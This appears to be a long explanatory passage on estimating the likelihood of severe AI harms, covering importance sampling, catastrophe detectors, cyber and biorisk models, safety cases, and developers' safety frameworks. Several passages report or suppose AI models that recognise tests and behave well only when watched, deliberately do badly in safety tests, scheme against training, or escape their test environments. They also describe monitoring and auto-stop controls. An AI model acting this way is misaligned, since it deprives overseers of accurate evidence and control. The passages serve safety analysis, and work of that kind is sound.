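Other researchers try to measure rare answers with fewer samples by using *importance sampling*. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers often, and then corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer once in ten tries and the real model once in a million, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. According to *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples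 than ordinary testing. The method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) can train the unsafe version without starting from an example of the failure. Both methods estimate the risk from a given request, so estimating the overall risk still requires knowing which requests people will send.

### Estimating a failure that nobody can produce

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding a request that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant and a second program, a *catastrophe detector*, that flags any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm. The center aims to use the structure of the two programs to estimate how often the detector would flag a suggestion.

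Suppose that the detector raises a flag only when 20 features of a suggestion are all extreme at once, and that each is extreme one time in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing. But if the features always become extreme together, the chance is one in 100. The shared password in the weight-theft example caused the same kind of error on a much smaller scale. The researchers therefore need to understand the network well enough to know which features become extreme together.

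The Center acknowledged in its proposal that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and importance sampling did best. Hilton explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the methods that used the network's structure still outperformed plain random sampling.

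*Competing with sampling* sets out a narrower goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025. For any network, an estimate from its structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that takes the same computing time. The researchers expect that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because training gives a network more structure for the method to use.

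Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached this goal for one simple kind of network. They start with the average and spread of the inputs and measures of how far the inputs depart from a bell curve, then calculate how each layer changes these statistics, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

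Those networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. A language model's inputs are whatever people type, and nobody can write a formula for how those inputs are distributed. The Center also does not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. The 2026 result makes the proposal more credible, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how likely a model it wants to release this year is to fail severely.

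### Nine models of cyberattacks

Most severe harm also depends on what people do with a model's answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, which range from an amateur who redirects a firm's invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. They followed the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model has the form

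yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One estimate of the annual damage from ransomware attacks on small businesses, carried out without AI, multiplies 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts per group, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, which comes to $102 million. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as spreading to other machines (65 per cent), collecting files (90 per cent) and encrypting them (80 per cent).

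The ransom portion of this estimate can be checked. The estimate implies that the groups, which have 100 members, collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues believe that roughly 3,000 people are in the trade. If the others earn as much per person, the total is about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and this comparison doesn't test the rest, which is the victims' cost of recovery.

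Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two sets of test tasks, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how likely each step of the attack would be to succeed and how many groups would take part. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The researchers combined the answers using the Monte Carlo method, with 100,000 draws.

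Nine human experts did this for the small-business ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, which was too much work to repeat for the other models, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five invented experts. The table gives the simulated experts' results for small-business ransomware.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
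|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| One that solves even the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first row, and about 100 times in the second. The most likely figure in the first row is almost the same as the figure without AI, but Murray and colleagues compared averages, and the small chance of very high losses raises the average. By that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models, most of all in the model of invoice fraud by an amateur.

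In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the highest losses and lowered the average. So part of the fall came from how Claude filled in the ranges rather than from any judgement about attackers.

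The human and simulated experts agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, with an average difference of under 6 per cent. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, where Claude's figures were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times Claude's. The ranges in the table are too narrow because they leave out this disagreement.

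Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities and that defenders do not improve their defences. These worst-case assumptions both raise the estimates. But the experts found extreme losses hard to judge and may have underestimated them. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the models can help to rank risks. This is plausible if the same errors affect every risk in the ranking, but that is less likely when each harm results from a different set of steps.

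### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Unlike ransomware, AI-assisted epidemics have no record to estimate from, so researchers have to ask people for their judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers then asked them to suppose that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent.

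These numbers can barely be tested against events. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97 per cent if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent. Ten such years would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, and the short time since 2025 provides almost no evidence.

Researchers can, however, check forecasts about the steps on the way to an epidemic. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's earlier predictions of how many novices would complete all three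 tasks. Thirty of the 77 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast of the success rate for novices with AI was about five times the rate the trial found. The virologists' median was about eight times that rate and the superforecasters' about three times. Most forecasters also expected AI to help, and the trial found no significant difference between the two groups, but it was small. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people succeeded in each, and the true success rate with AI could have been as high as 13 per cent.

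Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI too. Parry and colleagues mention that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what novices could do with today's models.

The same 77 people forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more. These two groups' estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, so whatever the true chance is, at least a quarter of the forecasters must be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

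The trial did little to settle this. Among forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, the median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers too, and people can converge on a wrong number. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median outbreak forecast only roughly doubled. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about other steps, such as how many people would try.

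### What critics object to

Critics of these estimates point first to loss of control, which has no record of past cases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes such scenarios as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early estimates have to rely heavily on experts. Murray and colleagues could compare ransom estimates with a known total, but no such total exists for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues add that experts also have no stable scientific consensus to rely on, because AI changes too fast for one to form.

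Testing has a different problem if a model with harmful aims can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose such a model passes three million tests but recognises 99 per cent of them. Only the 30,000 it did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, passing them all puts no upper bound on its failure rate.

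The Alignment Research Center has a partial answer. Even a harmful model that was very careful to behave well in tests would sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its chance of doing something catastrophic in a test would be tiny but still much higher than a harmless model's. Even a rough estimate of such tiny chances might therefore be enough to tell the two apart. So far no measurements support this argument, and it depends on the detector that nobody has built.

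Another complaint is that the numbers look more exact than they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how much cyber harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add each year. If only trusted customers had access, the highest estimate is $0.63 billion, below the paper's reference level of $1 billion. But the estimate depends on multipliers with no cited source, and a result 60 per cent higher would exceed $1 billion. The paper sensibly treats the figure as something to audit, but officials may remember only that it was below the reference level.

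Defenders of risk modelling reply that nobody should rely on the estimates' exact values. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), safety engineers use probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety factors and other kinds of analysis. This answers the complaint about decimal places, but it does not help when even the order of magnitude is in dispute, as it is for outbreaks.

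### The estimates inside a worst-case plan

Even a planner who gives up on estimating likelihoods and assumes the worst makes an implicit judgement about likelihood when she chooses what to fund. Suppose she spends $5 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the damage from a $1 billion failure. Judged by expected loss, the safeguard is worth its price only if the failure has at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year.

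She can fairly answer that her judgement is easier than a forecast, because she only needs to know whether the chance is above 1 per cent. If every serious estimate lies between 2 and 40 per cent, she should buy the safeguard, and further research would not change her mind. But if the estimates run from 0.01 to 10 per cent, the people who put the chance at 0.01 per cent will call the safeguard a waste of money. To answer them, she must argue about likelihood or give a reason for weighing the worst outcomes more heavily.

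Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of an AI's capabilities. This is an estimate of this kind, because it sets the chance of getting past the safeguards at 100 per cent. They defend the assumption with reports that attackers can still trick leading models into helping them, and they propose replacing it with a measured probability as safeguards improve. A worst-case assumption is much easier to discuss when a planner gives a reason for it, which better evidence can overturn, than when the planner presents it as mere caution.

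### Where an error below tenfold seems attainable

Testers can estimate a failure rate to within a factor of ten once they have seen two independent failures. If those occur in *n* tests, the observed rate is 2/*n*, and the 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from about 0.24/*n* to 7.2/*n*. An estimate this accurate is therefore realistic for invented citations, faulty code and any other malfunction that people can observe at least twice under ordinary conditions. Seeing a one-in-a-million failure twice takes a few million tests or a good record of real use.

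It also seems possible, most of the time, to estimate the likelihood of harmful answers that testers have not yet seen, if there are no more than about a hundred times as many real requests as test requests and users do not adapt. Jones and colleagues' 86 per cent success rate supports this, although a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

The answer is less clear for established crimes. The ransom check suggests that researchers can estimate the present harm from ransomware to within a factor of ten. For the harm with AI, the simulated experts' range extends about fourteenfold either way from its middle, without allowing for the gap between human and simulated experts. Better records of how attackers use AI could probably reduce this to less than tenfold for common crimes. They would help less with attacks on power grids, which are too rare to leave many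 records.

For a deliberate epidemic, the likelihood of success at a single step can be estimated to within a factor of ten. All three groups in the table came within a factor of eight, and a larger trial could measure novices' success directly. But many estimates for the whole chain of steps are certainly wrong by more than a factor of ten. The same is true of estimates for theft by a state, where the victims often do not know it has happened.

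The likelihood of loss of control is the hardest to estimate. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they don't know how often it recognises the test, how it would behave if it recognised it, or which further steps would lead to disaster. Until they can measure at least some of these, they have no basis for claiming to know the likelihood within a factor of ten. Even that accuracy would not always be enough, because in the three-failure example the worst-case plan was better when an estimate was 5.6 times too low.

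## How safety cases combine assumed failures with probability claims

A developer that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe within a factor of ten still has to decide whether to train or release a model. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing why it thinks the model is safe enough, so that others can check the reasoning. The conclusion is often about likelihood, for example that the model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. But many steps in the argument are worst-case assumptions, which the developer uses in place of probabilities it cannot estimate.

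### The parts of a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their systems were safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics said the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases grew out of that criticism, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Reviewers now treat a system as unsafe until its developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

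Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, including an objective, arguments and evidence. The *objective* is the top claim, which in their example is that a system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The *arguments* break this claim into sub-claims, such as that the model lacks a certain dangerous ability, until each is small enough to check. The *evidence* supports the smallest claims and might include test results and reports from outside red teams.

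The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the same example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model improves by more than that, the safety case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one.

A safety case can also fail because its argument was never sound. Engineers call a reason for doubting the argument a *defeater*. For example, a developer might cite a model's failure on a test as evidence that it cannot write working malware. A critic might then show that the model has written working malware, that the program grading the test was faulty, or that the test worked properly but had little to do with malware.

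### Four arguments that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI, using a procedure modelled partly on failure mode and effects analysis. Developers describe the whole system and its setting, list the outcomes it must not cause, and argue that its parts are unlikely to cause one, first individually and then acting together. The top claim is that the chance of a catastrophe during the period of use is below a required threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, which must be lower for worse catastrophes.

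They describe four types of argument, which differ in how much they let a developer assume.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main assumption or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Assumes that every restriction fails |
| Control | The model could not cause one under the present restrictions | Assumes that some models and users try their best to |
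| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves well | Estimates behaviour in real use from behaviour in tests |
| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Estimates how reliable the advisers are |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. Developers would then no longer be able to use worst-case assumptions, just as the possible harm increased. They can make an inability or control argument without knowing what a model is trying to do, but to argue that it is trustworthy they need to know this, and have to rely on tests that the model may recognise.

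Some developers may already have had to give up inability arguments about cyberattacks. For example, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, so it would have to show that its restrictions work.

Later researchers filled in and extended this outline. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that a developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Others have tried to measure how much confidence an argument deserves. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment decisions, but OpenAI now also wants a written case before training continues.

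### Can this model help a novice attack a computer system?

Suppose a developer wants to release a small model and claims that it cannot give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. The developer defines "serious help" as completing a step the novice cannot complete alone, in more than 5 per cent of attempts. The argument below follows the usual structure for showing that a model lacks a capability, and its figures are invented.

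| Step | Claim or condition | Assumed or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | The red team has found every important way a novice could use the model | Estimated, with 90% confidence |
| Tasks | The 60 test tasks represent the steps that defeat novices in real attacks | Estimated, with 90% confidence |
| Safeguards | The model runs with its safeguards off | Worst case |
| User | A skilled tester operates the model | Worst case |
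| Effort | Testers train the model on similar tasks and give it useful software | Worst case |
| Result | The model solves none of the 60 tasks, so its success rate is below 5% | Estimated, with 95% confidence |
| Next year | New software and prompts will not change the result | Estimated, with 95% confidence |

The limit of 5 per cent comes from the 3/*n* rule for tests that found no failures. If the four estimates are independent, the developer can be about 73 per cent confident in the whole argument, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.73.

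The worst-case steps do not appear in that sum. For example, the developer need not estimate how many novices get past the safeguards, because the testers used a model without any. But the assumption about effort depends on the testers' skill, and it will turn out to have been optimistic if hackers later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

### When cautious steps pile up

Now suppose the model solves 12 of the 60 tasks, or 20 per cent. The inability argument has failed, but the developer still doesn't know how much the model would help a real novice. Say that 1 novice in 10 could get past the safeguards, 1 in 20 could operate the model as well as the testers, and 1 in 5 would do the extra training, and that a novice needs all three to get any help.

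If these three are independent, only 1 novice in 1,000 would get what the testers got, and the model would help in 0.02 per cent of attempts. But people who can get past safeguards are probably better than most at the other two things. If the three overlap as much as possible, 1 novice in 20 would have all three, and the model would help in 1 per cent of attempts. The test result is therefore between 20 and 1,000 times too high, even though each assumption was reasonable.

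A pass under such strict conditions is good evidence of safety on the routes the testers tried. A failure mostly means that the developer needs another argument. The developer also cannot use the 20 per cent figure to rank this danger against weight theft unless its estimate for theft is equally cautious. It would do better to publish a best estimate next to the worst-case result, so that readers can see how much of the figure comes from caution.

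A cautious assumption in one step of a safety case does not make up for an optimistic assumption in another. In the earlier example, the model solved none of the tasks, but there was a 10 per cent chance that the red team had missed a route. The tasks might all have been about breaking into software, for instance, while real novices mostly need help writing fraudulent emails. If the model would help with 20 per cent of those attempts, the possible missed route adds 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percentage points, to the expected rate of help. Switching off the safeguards during testing and hiring better testers would not lower this figure, because these measures make the test stricter only for the routes on the list.

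*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the weak step is an assumption about detection time. A developer argues that a new kind of AI-enabled attack would do at most $1 billion of damage. Its reasons are that it would detect any such attack within a day and take the model offline within a week, and that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. But attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, and if they go undetected for six months, the speed of the developer's response hardly matters.

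### Putting a number on confidence

The probability in a top claim is different from confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. The prediction is like the top claim, and the forecaster's record justifies 95 per cent confidence in it.

They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a small, seven-component part of a cyber safety case to see what such confidence would take. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would have been about 70 per cent. They expect this to be harder still for a complete safety case, which has many more components.

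Even 95 per cent confidence in a safety argument is far too little for some objectives. Buhl and colleagues' example sets a limit of one in ten million a year. Suppose that if the argument is wrong, the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing the disaster. By the formula that Ord and colleagues used for particle colliders, a 5 per cent chance of a wrong argument contributes a risk of one in 20,000 a year, 500 times the limit. The developer would need 99.99 per cent confidence in the argument to bring this risk down to the limit. Clymer and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 per cent is much easier to defend.

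To estimate the probabilities of individual steps, Barrett and colleagues set up a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The experts gave estimates over up to five rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters. The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning the cyber template. It estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and a 19 per cent chance that models scheme to get round the training meant to reveal their abilities.

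When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the answers varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Some of the doubts are also too vague to score. For example, the panel gave 71 per cent to the doubt that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", and it is hard to say what would show that number was wrong.

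Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates usually illustrate these methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some of the methods give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the overall figure means little and is useful mainly for comparisons.

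A comparison can still show a developer where to focus. In the novice case, raising confidence in the routes and in the tasks from 90 to 95 per cent each would raise the total from 73 to 81 per cent. Removing all doubt about the test result and the coming year would raise it no further. The developer could also support the same claim with a second, unrelated argument. If two arguments were fully independent and each warranted only 78 per cent confidence, together they would give 95 per cent, though arguments about the same model by the same team are rarely independent.

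### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

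The financial journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes a case explaining how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Another team member then writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the case and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.

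The guidelines also contain worst-case rules. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically, without OpenAI first estimating how likely the alert is to be false. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. A false alarm wastes some training time, but a real alert might mean that a model is already outside its test environment.

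IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had begun applying these recommendations and expected to revise them. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training ran without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures were in force, but the evidence for the dissenting report and the individual vetoes is the September announcement that OpenAI was introducing them, which does not show that they had taken effect.

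### Leveson's criticism and the dissenting report

In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think it is. Clymer and colleagues report her related concern that authors leave out important dangers and reviewers fail to notice. A reviewer can check every claim in the document and still miss a route to harm that the authors never considered.

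AI developers have an extra motive to overlook flaws in their safety cases, because they want to release the products. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend giving people outside the company the explicit task of finding flaws. After investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, Charles Haddon-Cave made a similar proposal for "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case to accompany each safety case, and that regulators pay for enough of this work to match the developer's effort.

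OpenAI's dissenting report addresses part of Leveson's criticism. It makes someone responsible for finding what the safety case omits, and the authors cannot simply ignore the findings. It also gives the senior reviewers a second document. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they search independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on a safety case that never mentions the flaw, they may all miss it about half the time, and giving three reviewers a veto is then little safer than giving one to a single reviewer.

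But the dissenter works for the same company and may share the authors' assumptions and deadlines. She can't stop the run, and the head of research, one of the people who can, may also be responsible for it. OpenAI plans to count the quality of the safety case in such managers' performance reviews, which should help if the company rewards them for delaying a run as well as for finishing one.

Recent events at OpenAI give some reason for doubt. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees warned executives months before the company's models escaped from their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. This happened before the guidelines, which would require the training team to answer a dissenter's objections in writing, though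 the answer could still be a poor one.

OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up. This is only their side of the dispute, which was about contacts with outsiders and access to an executive's emails, not a dissenting report. Still, an employee who fears for her job may write a milder report.

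Outsiders have less to fear, but they need access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the arrangement much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

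Even a fearless dissenter with full access needs claims precise enough to disprove. She can refute "the model solves none of these 60 tasks" by getting the model to solve one, but she has no such test for "the model is well aligned". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should produce and publish evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing safety cases.

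Nobody yet knows how many flaws a dissenting report would catch. Buhl and colleagues say there is little evidence that safety cases themselves work, although most practitioners believe they do. OpenAI could roughly estimate how many flaws dissenters catch by planting known errors in practice safety cases and counting how many they find. If they found four in five, and did as well with real errors, a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw would fall to about 1 per cent. They would probably do worse with real errors, though, because testers can only plant errors they have thought of.

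## How frontier safety frameworks decide when to add safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case only when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Most developers use such a level, called a *capability threshold*, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

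### Assuming that someone will try

Frontier safety frameworks usually require developers to add specific safeguards if a model can do a specific dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High generally needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

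| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
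| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Nothing in the table depends on how many people want to misuse the model. Wisakanto and colleagues use a simple formula for misuse in which the developer assumes that someone will try (a probability of 1) and tests only whether the ability exists. This assumption is hardly pessimistic for a popular model. If one person in ten million would like to make a biological weapon, a model with a billion users has about a hundred such users. OpenAI adds that a danger may need strong safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

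Likelihood matters again once a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI then evaluates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind considers how often related harms have happened, and whether other public models already offer the same ability with few safeguards. Developers use the threshold to decide whether a model needs safeguards, then rely mostly on estimates of likelihood to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

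### Which dangers get a threshold

Developers also make rough judgments of likelihood when they choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not already cause it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

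The first criterion is similar to the plausibility standard that philosophers of precaution use to exclude far-fetched threats. The requirement that OpenAI can measure the ability is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with how likely or how bad a harm is. A developer cannot rule out an ability that nobody can measure. OpenAI puts several such abilities, including deliberately doing badly in safety tests, on a separate research list without High and Critical thresholds. But if testers cannot overcome this deception, OpenAI plans for them to use a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

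Companies disagree about which dangers need thresholds. OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold from the second version of its framework, partly because it thought society as a whole should respond to the problem. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a company needs to track dangers long before they become problems. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers manipulation again but calls its approach exploratory. It also counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses, a far lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*.

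Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 without explaining why. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic may now think these weapons are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, Anthropic used a likelihood estimate to decide which worst cases to plan for.

### When tests cannot rule an ability out

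A threshold is of little use until the developer also decides how much evidence it needs. Amazon, as quoted by METR, promises to add safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a stricter rule, the developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model has not crossed the threshold.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at solving 20 per cent of all tasks of some dangerous kind, and tests a model on a random sample of 60 of them. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, the developer can interpret the results as follows.

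| Tasks solved out of 60 | What the developer can conclude | Safeguards if it needs proof of danger | Safeguards if it must rule danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Below the threshold | No | No |
| 7 to 17 | Could be on either side | No | Yes |
| 18 or more | Above the threshold | Yes | Yes |

The two rules give different answers for success rates between about 12 and 28 per cent. With 600 tasks, they would differ only between about 17 and 23 per cent. So a developer who follows the stricter rule can avoid some unnecessary safeguards by paying for better tests, while one who waits for proof before adding safeguards has less reason to test thoroughly. However, more tasks do not help if they are the wrong kind.

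Someone who relies on likelihood estimates might also choose the stricter rule. If the safeguards cost $500 million and would prevent $20 billion of expected harm if the model has the ability, they are worth their cost when the chance that it has the ability is above 2.5 per cent. Waiting until the developer is nearly certain would make sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they would prevent.

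In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin but does not commit to doing the same every time.

The framework also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better prompts and supporting software. Taken literally, this means no test could ever rule out an ability. In practice, somebody has to decide that the testers have tried hard enough and that further surprises are too unlikely to matter, so the stricter rule still depends on a judgement of likelihood, now made at this point.

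### Decisions without proof in 2025

Anthropic used the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

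The trial was evidence that AI gave real help with one step, planning, but it could not show that a novice would then succeed in the laboratory. In Active Site's later trial, novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. Someone who required proof might have waited, but Anthropic added filters for questions about such weapons and strengthened protection for the model's weights. It expected the filters to affect only a very narrow set of topics, so most users would have lost little if the safeguards had proved unnecessary.

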